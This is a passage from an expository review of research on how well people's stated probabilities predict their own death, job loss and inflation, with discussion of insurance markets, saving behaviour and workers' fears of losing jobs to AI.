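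The effect of a spouse's death on people's answers is also hard to explain by shared genes, because spouses are not blood relatives. Hurd and McGarry expected this effect to be largely psychological, though they note evidence that bereavement itself increases the risk of death. The death of a sibling, who does share the respondent's genes, made no difference. So grief, or a reminder of death, probably influences the answers somewhat.

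General gloom does not seem to be the explanation, however. Deaths in the family had no consistent effect on how people rated their current health, while new diagnoses generally made those ratings worse. Hurd and McGarry conclude that the survival answers include an expectation about the future and are not just a second rating of present health.

### Who died

By 1994, 183 of the 11,090 people had died, 10,642 were alive, and the status of the other 265 was unknown. Those who died had given themselves, on average, a 45 percent chance of living to 75 and a 28 percent chance of living to 85. The survivors' averages were 65 and 43 percent. The answers therefore showed discrimination. But this was not a test of calibration, because the question was about reaching 75 and the deaths all came within two years.

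A gap of 20 points could arise simply because sick people know that they are sick, which the survey had also recorded. To test for incremental validity, Hurd and McGarry used a logistic regression, a model that estimates each person's probability of dying, p, from several facts at once:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × answer + (weights × other facts)

Here the answer runs from 0 to 1, and the other facts included age, sex, race, income, wealth, schooling, smoking, body weight and nine diseases. The estimate of b was −1.03, so the odds of dying were 2.8 times as high for someone who answered 0 percent as for someone who answered 100 percent and was the same in every other recorded respect. If 10 in every 1,000 people who answered 100 percent died within two years, about 28 in every 1,000 otherwise similar people who answered 0 percent would.

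Hurd and McGarry then added people's ratings of their own health. The estimate of b shrank to −0.60, which lowers the 28 to about 18. It was still statistically significant, so people's answers contained information that their medical history and health rating did not. Some of this may be private, such as a symptom they had not mentioned to a doctor.

The whole model nevertheless explained very little about who died. Its pseudo R-squared, before the health ratings went in, was 0.025. The formula is

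pseudo R² = 1 − (L₀ / L₁)^(2/n)

where n is the number of people, L₁ is the probability the model gives to the deaths and survivals that actually occurred, and L₀ is the same probability if everybody gets the average risk. An ordinary R-squared can reach 1, but this one can't. Only 1.7 percent of the sample died, so giving everybody a 1.7 percent risk is already a good forecast, and even a model that knew exactly who would die would score only about 0.16. The score of 0.025 is thus about a sixth of the maximum, which is better than it looks but still low. Adding the survival answers to the other facts had raised it by 7 percent, from roughly 0.023.

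The answers predict death only in a modest sense. Death rates differed between answers, but the two-year rate was below 8 percent for every answer on the scale. Anyone using the answers to identify who would die by 1994 would have been wrong nearly every time. The answers are more useful for comparing groups. An insurer with 10,000 customers who say 20 percent and 10,000 who say 80 percent should expect more deaths in the first group.

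People also missed some risks that the survey had recorded. After allowing for the other facts, former smokers were about 53 percent more likely to die than people who had never smoked, but the two groups gave themselves almost identical chances of living to 75.

However, an early version of *How do subjective mortality beliefs affect the value of social security* (Dai, Sun and Webb, 2024) reported that people's answers about their own survival did not predict survival after controlling for health and socioeconomic status. The studies may disagree because they used different controls. Hurd and McGarry's estimate fell by almost half when they added a single question about health, and a more detailed medical record might reduce it further.

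### Longer follow-ups

Michael Hurd reported in 2009 on a longer follow-up of the American respondents. Differences between their answers predicted survival well at the low end of the scale but hardly at all at the high end. People who said 10 percent were less likely to survive than people who said 50, but those who said 100 were not noticeably more likely to survive than those who said 80. The group as a whole had also underestimated its survival, which shows how much the earlier agreement with the 1990 life table depended on the table's survival rates also being too low.

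Elder (2007), in *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study*, used interviews up to 2004 and found that death rates fell steadily as people's stated chance of living to 75 rose, except among those who answered 100 percent. That group died at a higher rate than people who gave any other answer above 50 percent. It seems to include both very healthy people and people who did not think much about the question.

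The pattern was similar in South Korea. Kim and Kim (2017), in *Subjective life expectancy is a risk factor for perceived health status*, followed 10,244 people from 2006 to 2014. People who put their chance of survival at 0 percent died at 2.1 times the rate of those who said 90 to 100 percent. The rate was 1.5 times as high for people who said 30 to 40 percent and 1.16 times as high for those who said 70 to 80 percent, though this last difference could be due to chance.

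One likely reason is that bad news is more specific than good news. A person with heart failure has a definite reason to say 20 percent, while a healthy person has no comparable reason to say 95 percent rather than 80. Fennell (2023), in *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Survival Probabilities Among Older Adults with Pain*, found some support for this. Among 7,075 Americans aged 57 to 89, those in pain were more likely to give low answers that turned out to be right. Bago d'Uva, Erdogan-Ciftci and colleagues (2015), in *Who Can Predict Their Own Demise*, found that people with less education or lower cognitive functioning predicted their own deaths less accurately.

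A second Korean study gives more support to the expressive view. Choi, Kim and Yoo (2020), in *Subjective expectations for future and mortality among middle-aged and older adults*, sorted twelve questions about the future into groups, including one about respondents' own lives and one about the nation. People with negative expectations about their own lives died at 1.65 times the rate of others. For negative expectations about the nation, the rate was 1.20 times that of others. The country's prospects don't affect individual deaths that much, so perhaps people in poor health are more pessimistic about everything. If so, this general pessimism may also explain some of the link between survival answers and death. The stronger link for personal expectations suggests that it doesn't explain all of it.

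### Elder's criticism

Elder argues that people's answers don't reflect the most basic fact about mortality, that the risk of dying rises with age. The hazard, meaning the chance that someone alive at a given age dies within a year, rises from under 2 percent for an American man of 65 to over 12 percent at 85.

If a 65-year-old's yearly risk of dying stayed constant, the chance of living to 85 would be the square of the chance of living to 75. Someone who says 70 percent for 75 would then have to say 49 percent for 85, or less if the risk rises with age. Of 817 people aged 65, 46 percent gave an answer for 85 that was at least as high as the square of their answer for 75, which implies a yearly risk that stays flat or falls.

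The error is large among men of 65, who on average put their chance of living to 75 at 67 percent and to 85 at 48 percent. These answers imply a 33 percent chance of dying before 75 and, for those who reach 75, a 29 percent chance of dying before 85. The life-table figures are 26 and 55 percent.

People also barely updated their answers as they got older. Each year survived raises the life-table chance of living to 75 by about 0.9 percentage points, but respondents' answers rose by only 0.01 points a year. Their answers did not follow improvements in public health either. Between 1992 and 2004, the life-table chance of living to 75 for people aged 55 to 65 rose from 70 to 76 percent, while the average answer rose from 64 to 65 percent.

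Interviewers asked people over 65 how likely they were to live another 11 to 15 years. Elder compared the answers one group gave in the early 1990s with the group's actual survival to 2004.

| Age at first interview | Average answer (%) | Life table (%) | Alive after 11 years (%) | Average answer of those still alive (%) | Average answer of those who had died (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65–69 | 54 | 51 | 71 | 59 | 47 |
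| 70–74 | 51 | 37 | 56 | 53 | 49 |
| 75–79 | 38 | 21 | 42 | 43 | 35 |
| 80–84 | 33 | 9 | 25 | 36 | 33 |
| 85–89 | 31 | 3 | 9 | 34 | 31 |

After 11 years, most people were still a few years short of the age in the question, so the share still alive should be somewhat higher than an accurate answer. Even so, the oldest group gave itself a 31 percent chance, and only 9 percent survived. The answers were also poor at distinguishing who would survive at these ages. Among people in their eighties, survivors had given answers only about three percentage points higher than those who died.

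Elder then compared the answers with life tables as predictors of who would survive. Among people over 65, a model with only the life-table probability had a pseudo R-squared of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for a model with only the person's own answer. He concludes that researchers who want to forecast deaths in this age group would do much better with a published life table.

The 2006 survey produced perhaps the most awkward result for the belief view. Interviewers asked some respondents how many out of 100 people of their age and sex would live to a given age, told them the life-table figure, and asked again about their own chances. People under 65 had guessed about ten people too low. For each point by which the life table exceeded their guess, they raised their own stated chance by only 0.03 points, an amount indistinguishable from zero. Elder infers that people base their guesses about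 the population on their expectations for themselves, rather than the reverse.

Hurd and McGarry had already offered one of several replies to this in their 1995 article. They noted that answers barely rose with age among people in their fifties, which could be sensible because death rates were falling. A man of 50 who relied on the projected life table for 2000 would put his chance of living to 75 at 60 percent, and so would a man of 56 who relied on the 1990 table. Elder objects that people who foresee longer lives should not be pessimistic about living to 75, but his respondents were.

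Illness explains some of the failure to update. People's chances of reaching a given age rise as they get closer to it, but they also get sicker, which can cancel out the rise. When Elder held diagnoses, disabilities and self-rated health constant, answers about living to 85 rose by 0.60 points a year, almost exactly as fast as the life table. Answers about living to 75 still rose by only 0.18 points. He also found that people eventually learn that the risk of dying rises with age. Among those under 66, the median implied chance of getting from 75 to 85 was 70 percent, but among people aged 70 to 74, the median answer about living to 85 was 50 percent.

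Elder's comparison with life tables is also weaker evidence against people's answers than it appears. The tables did well because he pooled people in their sixties with people in their eighties, and age alone predicts much of the difference in survival across that range. But a life table gives every woman of 70 the same chance, so it can't help a researcher tell two of them apart. The proper test is whether the answers add information to the table, and they did. After controlling for the life-table probability, an answer ten points higher was associated with a survival rate 1.4 points higher. Elder accepts that the answers contain such information but calls the amount modest.

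People's reluctance to use the ends of the scale, which Comerford describes, may also explain part of the flatness, and it could affect even those who understand aging well. It could account for some of the optimism among people in their eighties. It doesn't explain why people didn't change their answers in response to life-table figures, though people who ignored these statistics about strangers did respond to their own cancer diagnosis.

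Elder gives convincing evidence that the average answers aren't accurate probabilities, especially for people over 80. It is much weaker evidence that the answers aren't beliefs, because a person can be quite wrong about how fast mortality rises with age and still know that they are sicker than their neighbor.

### Retirement, benefits and annuities

American workers can start claiming Social Security, the state pension, at 62, but the monthly payment is higher if they wait, so waiting is a better deal for people who live long. Economists' standard theory of saving also implies that people who expect long lives should retire later, since they have more years of retirement to pay for.

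Hurd, Smith and Zissimopoulos found in *The Effects of Subjective Survival on Retirement and Social Security Claiming* (2002) that people who gave themselves a very low chance of survival retired and claimed Social Security earlier than others. The effects were "not large", and the great majority of workers claimed as soon as they could, regardless of how long they expected to live.

Noise in the answers could hide a stronger link to behavior. If some people who say 50 really mean 80, the difference in behavior between those who say 50 and those who say 80 will look smaller than it is. *Probabilistic Thinking and Early Social Security Claiming* (2006) tries to remove the noise by predicting each person's answer from known risk factors, then relating the predicted answer to claiming. Among people still working at 62, raising everyone's chance of living to 75 by five points would cut the share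 who claim before 64 from 29.6 to 27.7 percent.

That is a noticeable effect for five points, but the method discards whatever part of the answer a researcher could not have predicted from the records, including any private information. The risk factors may also affect claiming directly, because someone in bad health may need the money sooner or find work too hard. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence about beliefs than its size suggests.

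Newer work gives other reasons to expect a weak link between survival beliefs and claiming age. In the early version of their paper, Dai and colleagues calculated that differences in survival beliefs have little effect on the best age to claim, so those differences could not explain why so many people claim early. In *Early Social Security Claiming and Slow Asset Decumulation*, Duffy and Li (2025) set up an experiment modeled on the current American rules in which claiming early was not the best choice. Participants claimed early anyway, and spent their savings more slowly than they should have. Early claiming outside the experiment therefore does not show that people expect to die young, or that those who said they expected a long life were insincere.

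Results on saving and investment are similarly weak. Elder mentions earlier work that found no link between survival answers and how fast retired people spent their wealth, and mixed results for retirement and total savings. He then looked at stocks, on the theory that people with longer to live can take more short-term risk. In his first estimate, raising the stated chance of living to 75 from 0 to 100 percent was associated with holding 11 percentage points more of one's wealth in stocks and mutual funds. The difference fell to 4.9 points when he controlled for education, race and household, and to 2.1 points when he also controlled for total wealth. The 2.1-point difference was statistically significant, but he describes it as of marginal economic importance.

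Annuities offer a more direct test, because the buyer pays a lump sum and receives an income until death. Someone who expects to die at 70 should not want one. Few Americans buy annuities, and economists have long wondered why. *Survival Pessimism and the Demand for Annuities* (O'Dea and Sturrock, 2023) builds on evidence that people misjudge their mortality risk. In its model of saving over a lifetime, pessimism about survival can lower demand for annuities substantially.

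Arapakis and Wettstein (2023), in *What matters for annuity demand*, looked at who actually held annuities, using 32,179 interviews with Americans aged 55 to 65. For each person they calculated an objective life expectancy, O, from tables that took account of sex, race, education, age and year of birth. They estimated a subjective life expectancy, S, from the two survival answers, and defined pessimism as O − S. On average, people aged 55 to 59 were too pessimistic by 1.6 years. The result, in percentage points, was

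chance of holding an annuity = 0.20 × O + 0.023 × S + other terms

About 8.8 percent of people ever buy an annuity. Being a year less pessimistic, which means expecting to live a year longer with the same objective life expectancy, adds 0.023 percentage points to that share. Removing the average pessimism of 1.6 years would add about 0.04 points. An extra year of objective life expectancy adds 0.20 points, nearly nine times as much as an extra year of subjective life expectancy.

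People probably don't act on a life expectancy they don't believe in. The objective figure depends partly on education and race, which are also related to wealth and to dealings with financial companies, so much of its effect may have nothing to do with longevity. The subjective figure comes from only two answers, which are noisy because people round and often say 50 percent, and this noise makes its effect look smaller. With the fullest set of controls, both effects were statistically significant only at the looser 10 percent level. The order was reversed for the share of wealth people held in annuities. After Arapakis and Wettstein controlled for health, objective life expectancy no longer had a significant effect, while pessimism still had a marginally significant one.

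## Testing answers about losing one's job

A worker's stated chance of losing their job within twelve months is easier to test than a stated chance of living to 75, because the outcome is known within a year. Researchers can therefore test calibration as well as discrimination.

The Health and Retirement Study asks respondents who have jobs how likely they are to lose them. Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, was the first to compare their answers with later job losses. He found that the answers predicted job loss even after he controlled for the demographic factors usually associated with it.

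Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, repeated the test with 26,640 answers from the same survey, mostly from workers in their fifties and early sixties. He counted only involuntary job losses, leaving out people who quit or retired. The average stated chance was 15.7 percent, but only 3.1 percent lost their job within the year, so the average answer was about five times too high. The answers still helped predict job loss among workers with the same recorded industry, occupation, wage, time in the job, age and sex. Among these similar workers, each extra percentage point in the answer went with an extra 0.08 percentage points of actual risk. Someone who said 60 percent was about 4 percentage points more likely to lose their job than a similar worker who said 10 percent, which is a large difference when the average risk is about 3 percent.

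A slope of 0.08 looks tiny, but random error in the answers flattens it. Suppose workers know their real risk and their answers add a constant exaggeration and some random error. Then

slope = variance of real risks / variance of answers

The answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 25 points. A slope of 0.08 would then mean that real risks had a standard deviation of about 7 points, which is large compared with the average risk of 3 percent. Some workers would be much more likely than others to lose their jobs, and would know it. But on the same assumptions, more than nine-tenths of the variation in the answers would come from things other than real risk, such as rounding, misunderstanding or mood.

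Pessimistic people may also tend to work in insecure jobs, which would link answers to outcomes even if nobody knew anything about the coming year. To check this, Hendren compared each person's answers with the same person's answers in other years, so someone who said 40 percent every year would not affect the estimate. The slope fell only to about 0.07.

### Germany and Australia

Dickerson and Green (2009), in *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity*, ran similar tests on national surveys that cover younger workers too. The German survey asks about the next two years and offers a scale in steps of ten. Dickerson and Green's estimates, from 43,207 answers given between 1999 and 2005, imply these rates of job loss:

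| Stated chance (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost their job within two years (%) | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 24 | 25 | 42 |

Apart from the first two columns, the rate rises at every step, so discrimination is good. Calibration is poor, because everyone who saw any risk overestimated it. Even among people who were certain of losing their job, most kept it. People who said there was no chance slightly underestimated the risk. Because they made up 42 percent of respondents, they account for about a quarter of all job losses.

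People who said 100 stand out more here than in the survival studies, where that answer seemed to come both from very healthy people and from people who hadn't thought about the question. Some of these workers presumably had a contract that was due to end. Their odds of losing their job were 11.6 times those of people who said 0, and 6.3 times after Dickerson and Green adjusted for temporary contracts, recent unemployment and other recorded facts. So the records contained only part of what these workers knew.

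The German survey can also be used to compare numerical answers with verbal ones. Until 1998 it offered four answers, from "definitely not" to "definitely", and in 1999 it switched to the numerical scale without changing the question. The numerical answers predicted job loss somewhat better, including among the 6,696 people who answered in both years. The comparison within this group slightly favors the numerical scale, because only people with jobs answered the question. The group therefore leaves out anyone who correctly said "definitely" in 1998, lost their job and was still out of work in 1999, but it doesn't leave out people who lost their jobs after answering in 1999.

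Very exact numbers did not improve the predictions. Australian respondents could give any whole number, and when Dickerson and Green rounded the few hundred unusual answers above 25, such as 67, to the nearest ten, the predictions got very slightly better. A small minority of respondents also misunderstood the questions. In 5.3 percent of the Australian interviews, the stated chances of losing the job and of leaving it voluntarily added up to more than 100 percent, although one person can't leave the same job both ways.

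### Why the average is too high

The average stated chance exceeded the actual rate in the first three countries below. In the Netherlands, the comparison depends on what counts as losing a job.

| Country and years | Period in the question | Average stated chance (%) | Actual rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly over 50, 1992–2013 | 12 months | 15.7 | 3.1 |
| Germany, 1999–2005 | 2 years | 21.4 | 9.7 |
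| Australia, 2001–2007 | 12 months | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| Netherlands, 2010–2016 | 12 months | 17.7 | 3.8 to 21.9 |

The Dutch figures come from *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances* (Pettinicchi and Vellekoop, 2019), which linked 19,670 survey answers to official employment records. Within twelve months, 21.9 percent of the workers' contracts had ended. Excluding workers who got a new contract with the same firm lowers the figure to 18.1 percent, almost exactly the average answer. But only 3.8 percent of all the workers went on unemployment benefits. The average answer is therefore either accurate or nearly five times too high, depending on whether respondents took "losing your job" to mean the end of a contract or unemployment. The records also don't separate people who left by choice from those who had to leave.

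The choice of definition is a less likely explanation for the American and Australian results, because the outcomes measured there matched the survey questions more closely. Workers quitting before they could lose their jobs doesn't explain much either. In Australia, a 10-point rise in the stated chance of job loss was associated with only a 0.4-point rise in quitting. Dickerson and Green also considered whether workers had correctly expected to lose their jobs but misjudged when. Only another 1.9 percent lost their jobs in the second year, however, and workers who had stated higher chances were no more likely to be among them.

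*Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), a Reserve Bank of Australia study, raises the possibility that workers who expect to lose their job may work harder to keep it, which is harder to rule out. An honest answer of 40 percent would then turn out too high, partly because the worker's belief led to the extra effort.

Hendren attributes the excess in Americans' answers partly to the same upward errors near 0 that probably inflated the teenagers' answers about dying. He also says workers may really be too pessimistic.

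If worry makes workers overestimate their risk of losing a job, it does not make them pessimistic about finding another. Australians who went on to lose their jobs had put the chance that their next job would be at least as good at about two-thirds, on average, but a little under half found such a job within a year. These answers don't fit general pessimism, because they were too optimistic, or guessing toward the middle, because their average was further from 50% than the actual rate. In the Reserve Bank study, however, workers who most overestimated their risk of losing a job were slightly more likely to underestimate their chance of finding one, so some individuals may be pessimists even if workers as a group are not.

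People don't always overestimate their risk of losing a job, and some overestimate it by much less than double. *Perceptions of Economic Insecurity* reports that Americans in the 1990s judged their job prospects quite accurately, even though the same people overestimated their risk of burglary. Balleer, Duernecker and Forstner (2026) found that German workers overestimated their chance of separating from their job within two years by about 6 percentage points, or 45 percent.

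The size of the error may change with the economy. According to the Reserve Bank study, Australians' answers rose by more than their real risk in the 2001 downturn and again in the global financial crisis. By contrast, *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles* (Du, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that average expectations in the United States reacted too slowly, compared with machine-learning forecasts based on about 600 economic indicators available at the time. Average expectations still partly tracked the actual rate of job loss, with a correlation of 0.51 since 2013.

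These results are hard to reconcile, partly because the two studies measured real risk differently. Both suggest that workers are better at comparing their own risk of losing their job with a colleague's than at judging how a recession changes everyone's risk. Party loyalty may also affect how some workers interpret news of a recession.

### Why almost nobody sells unemployment insurance

People can buy private insurance for their lives, homes and health, but there is no thriving private market for insurance against losing a job. Hendren argues that such a market fails because workers know too much about their own risk.

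Suppose an insurer offers 1,000 workers a policy that pays $10,000 if they lose their job within a year (the numbers are invented). The insurer can't tell the workers apart, but 900 know their risk is 2 percent, 90 know it is 10 percent, and ten know it is 80 percent. If everyone buys, the insurer should expect 18 + 9 + 8 = 35 claims and has to charge $350 each to break even.

The expected payout for each of the 900 safest workers is only $200, so the premium is 75 percent too high for them. If nobody will pay more than 60 percent above their expected payout, they stay out. The insurer now expects 17 claims from the remaining 100 workers and has to charge $1,700 each. The 90 workers with a 10 percent risk would pay at most $1,600, so they leave too. The remaining ten would have to pay $8,000 each for a policy that pays out at most $10,000.

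Hendren's measure of the problem is the pooled price ratio. For a worker with risk p it is

T(p) = [m / (1 − m)] × [(1 − p) / p]

where m is the average risk of everyone whose risk is at least p. For the safest workers in the example, T = (0.035 / 0.965) × (0.98 / 0.02) = 1.78, a markup of 78 percent. (It is slightly more than 75 because workers in his model pay only if they keep their job.) If workers at every level of risk are unwilling to pay the markup that T requires, no policy can make money at any price.

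He then estimated how much people would pay for insurance and how much insurers would need to charge. Households cut their food spending by 7 to 10 percent when someone becomes unemployed. Some had expected the job loss and cut back earlier, so he puts the full effect at 8 to 13 percent. Under a common assumption about how much people dislike risk, this implies they would pay 16 to 26 percent above the fair price for insurance. A second method, based on what households do before the job loss, gives about 60 percent. From the survey answers, he estimated that insurers would need a markup of at least 70 percent and probably more than 300 percent.

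The usual alternative explanation for why there is no market for job-loss insurance is that insured workers would take less care to keep their jobs. Hendren points out that this can't explain it by itself, because a very small policy would hardly change anyone's behavior. Such a policy would still attract workers about to lose their jobs.

PayCheck Guardian began selling insurance against job loss in 2008 and stopped in 2009. Industry consultants said that people at higher risk of losing their jobs were more likely to buy it "because they know their situation better than an insurance company might". A later company, IncomeAssure, charged more than six times the price that would just cover expected claims, by Hendren's rough calculation.

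This is useful evidence because insurers lose money if workers have private information, whatever workers tell a survey. But the required markup is calculated from the same survey answers that are being tested, so the evidence isn't entirely independent. PayCheck Guardian also opened during a severe recession, when an insurer could have failed even if its customers had no private information.

The lack of a private market for unemployment insurance also casts doubt on some of the high answers. By Hendren's estimates, a worker who said 50 had about a 6 percent chance of losing their job, so a policy that paid $10,000 would cost the insurer about $600 on average. Anyone who believed the chance was 50 percent should be happy to pay several thousand dollars for it, and if there were many such people, insurers could make a large profit by selling to them. It seems likely that many of these workers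 were right to think they were in more danger than people who said 0, but did not quite believe the number they gave, though they may instead distrust insurers or already rely on government benefits.

### What workers do when they expect to lose their job

Hendren found that the husbands and wives of workers at risk also responded. When a worker put the chance of job loss above 50 percent, their spouse was 2 percentage points more likely to have started working than the spouse of someone who said 0. That is a large difference, since only 3.9 percent of spouses started working between one interview and the next. It was about the same among couples in which the worker kept the job, which suggests that spouses were responding to the risk rather than to the loss itself. Answers from two years earlier showed no such connection, so the difference probably wasn't just due to families in which spouses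 often move in and out of work. A couple can share an unfounded fear, but taking a job requires enough effort to suggest that the fear was more than a passing mood.

In a separate American survey, household heads cut their food spending by 2.7 percent in the year before they became unemployed, while they still had a job and their income had not fallen. This shows that people often know a job loss is coming, but the survey did not ask for probabilities, so it doesn't show whether stated probabilities capture that knowledge.

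A more demanding test uses the permanent income hypothesis, the theory that people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. Suppose two workers lose their jobs on the same day, and one had put the chance of this at 90 percent and the other at 0. The first should already have cut back, so their spending should fall less when the job ends. Stephens found little evidence of this. Household spending fell considerably after a job loss, but by about as much for those who had expected it as for those who hadn't.

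The Australian results agree with his. *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* reports that households cut their total spending by about 9 percent in the year of unemployment, and that the cut did not depend on whether the worker had expected to lose the job. Grocery spending fell by 7 percent, so the cuts went beyond luxuries.

Dias da Silva, Rusinova and Weißler (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Consumption effects of job loss expectations*, using the European Central Bank's survey of consumers in six countries. Spending fell after an unexpected job loss but did not fall significantly after one the worker had fully expected. The effect was strongest among workers who had little money at hand, were older or were pessimistic about the labor market.

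The European survey asks about the next three months rather than the next year, which may explain the difference. People know more about the near future, and quarterly interviews show more precisely when their spending changes. But the data do not distinguish workers who had to leave from those who chose to. Someone who has decided to leave can honestly answer 100 percent and have no reason to worry about affording groceries. Dias da Silva and colleagues partly address this with a check limited to people who looked for work afterwards.

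One of the theory's predictions also failed in Europe. Workers who had expected to lose their job but kept it should have spent more after the good news, but they didn't. Perhaps they thought they could still lose it later. Or some of them may never have believed the high probabilities they gave.

Respondents in that survey were also rather careless about the time period. In 2020, some of them estimated their chance of losing their job over both the next three months and the next twelve, and about two-thirds gave the same number for both. The same number makes sense for someone who says 0 or whose contract ends next month, but most jobs that could disappear within three months could also disappear later in the year, so the twelve-month number should usually be higher.

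The Dutch study provides better evidence on saving because Pettinicchi and Vellekoop took people's wealth and car ownership from official records. A gloomy respondent may describe their finances as worse than they are, but this would not affect the records. Workers who gave higher chances of losing their job saved more, held fewer risky assets, and bought cheaper cars, fewer of them new. Economists call this precautionary saving, or putting money aside in case income falls.

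Fear of unemployment may also affect pay. In *Job Insecurity and Wages*, Campbell, Carruth and colleagues (2007) found that British men's fear of unemployment helped predict later unemployment even after accounting for the recorded facts, and that men with high fears had slower wage growth. Fear may make men less willing to ask for a raise. But workers at struggling firms also get smaller raises and have good reason to fear losing their jobs, so the fear may not have caused the slower wage growth.

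### Fear of losing one's job to AI

Economists have begun to ask workers about AI as a cause of job loss. *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026), a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports on a survey of about 1,300 American household heads in December 2024 and again in December 2025. The share of workers who worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5 percent to just over 10 percent, while 60 percent expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. The two figures are consistent, because an industry can lay off a few percent of its workers while nearly everyone else stays.

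The 10 percent is the share of workers who chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of agreement with "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI", not a stated probability. A worker could reasonably agree while thinking the chance is 5 percent, if losing the job would ruin them, or disagree while thinking it is 50 percent, if they are about to retire.

It is also unclear how much workers know about this risk. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that people most often expected AI to replace them in occupations where early evidence suggests automation might occur, so workers at risk may have some awareness of it. But in an experiment in *Creative destruction* (2026), people who designed games expected their own to outsell those made by AI, when in fact the AI's games sold better. They changed their minds only after seeing the AI at work. A worker who can recognize the signs of an ordinary layoff,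 such as a lost contract or a canceled project, may still not foresee a new kind of competitor.

In a second Boston brief, *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) found that workers worried about AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year. On the usual theory, workers who fear for their jobs should save more. The comparison adjusted for income, age, education, occupation and whether the person's saving rate had already fallen the year before. Adjusting for that earlier fall partly accounts for people whose finances, or whose view of them, are always bad. Only about a tenth of workers were worried even in 2025, so the estimate depends on a fairly small group.

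Chapleau and colleagues suggest that the worried workers may already have been in financial distress, or expected to be soon, and so were less able or willing to save. High prices seem to have made this worse. In 2025, about 41 percent of workers said they could not afford the goods and services they had bought the year before. Of these, 35 percent expected a lower saving rate, compared with 11 percent of other workers. Among people who could afford less, those who also worried about AI were even more likely to expect to save less.

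Timing could produce the same result without any distress at the start. Suppose a worker is sure that AI will take their job in June. From January to May they save an extra $500 a month as a precaution. From June to December they have no wage and withdraw $1,000 a month to live on. Over the year they add an extra $2,500 to their savings and withdraw $7,000. If surveyed the previous December about the year ahead, this worker should expect to save less, while a colleague who thinks the danger is five years away should expect to save more. Chapleau and colleagues make the same point briefly, noting that the usual prediction assumes people don't expect to lose their job soon.

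Workers in Luxembourg behaved more as the usual theory predicts. Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi found in *Threats of AI?* that those who saw a greater risk from AI and other advanced technology paid more into voluntary pension plans. The effect came mainly from people who typically have less stable jobs. This fits poorly with the Boston explanation, since workers in unstable jobs should be among the first to run out of money to save.

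But the American workers said what they expected to save over the next year, while the Luxembourg study looked at pension contributions. Money in a pension is usually hard to withdraw before retirement, so it is of little use to someone who expects to lose their job soon. Pension saving makes more sense for someone who expects a shorter or worse-paid career. Workers can also respond without saving anything, for example by retraining, which can cost money. *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain* (Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment, 2022) describes a survey of 18,000 workers in which those who felt more at risk from technology were more willing to retrain.

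People who sincerely expect to lose their jobs can therefore save either more or less than they otherwise would, depending on how soon they expect it to happen, whether they have money to spare and what else they could do about it. Unless researchers used theory to predict beforehand which would happen, finding that worried workers save less doesn't show that the worry is insincere, and finding that they save more is only modest evidence that it is real. Saving under the threat of war is even harder to interpret, because people who doubt they will live to spend their money have a reason not to save it.

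## Testing answers about inflation and stock prices

Inflation is a shared event, so researchers can't compare people who experienced it with people who did not, as they did with deaths and job losses. They can still measure how far off people were. Squaring each person's error and averaging over everybody gives

average squared error = variance of the forecasts + (average forecast − outcome)²

The variance measures how much respondents disagree, and the other term measures the error they share. Interviewing more people gives a better estimate of both for that year, but it can't show whether people usually make the shared error or were unlucky that year. If a war pushes up the price of oil in March, most inflation forecasts made in February will be too low.

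Researchers need many years of forecasts to tell habit from luck. They can then test a different kind of discrimination, whether people gave higher forecasts before years of high inflation than before years of low inflation. Interviewing 1,000 people a year for twenty years produces 20,000 forecasts but only twenty outcomes to compare them with. Monthly interviews don't provide twelve times as many independent outcomes, because the twelve months from June share eleven months with the twelve months from July.

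Answers about inflation are easier to score than answers about a recession, because inflation is a number and a single outcome shows how far off an answer was.

### Household forecasts and later inflation

In the summer of 2010, Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked 771 Americans what would happen to prices over the next twelve months (*Inflation Expectations and Behavior*, 2015). They asked again about five months later, and 734 people answered.

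| | Summer 2010 | Early 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast (%) | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Median forecast (%) | 3 | 3 |
| Inflation over the next 12 months (%) | 3.8 | 2.9 |

The average forecast was close in 2010 but almost two points too high in 2011. The median forecast was 0.8 points too low in 2010 and almost exactly right in 2011. A minority of very high forecasts pulled the average up, so how accurate households look depends on which measure is used.

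Neither summary describes individuals well. The forecasts had a standard deviation between 5 and 6 points. If it was 5.5, the formula above gives a typical error of about 5.5 points per person in 2010, although the average forecast was off by only 0.3 points.

Respondents also gave the percent chance that inflation would fall in each of ten ranges. From these answers Armantier and colleagues estimated the middle half of each person's expectations, which the person in effect gave a 50 percent chance of containing actual inflation. If people's stated chances were accurate, about half of these estimated ranges should contain it. Actual inflation fell inside the range for 78.3 percent of respondents in the first survey and 47.5 percent in the second. Armantier and colleagues describe the first result as good calibration and the second as poor, but the 78.3 percent could just as well mean that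 people were less sure than they needed to be. It is hard to tell with only one outcome per survey, and the researchers call their evidence on accuracy anecdotal.

The largest errors probably came from people who are uncomfortable with numbers. Respondents who skipped key questions, or contradicted themselves in later investment choices, gave higher and more erratic forecasts. They also scored lower on a six-question test of numeracy and financial literacy, had less education and lower incomes, and were more often women. The wording of the question may also have had a small effect. Half the respondents forecast the "rate of inflation" and half the "prices of the things I usually spend money on". Forecasts of the second kind averaged 0.3 to 0.5 points higher, though that difference could be due to chance.

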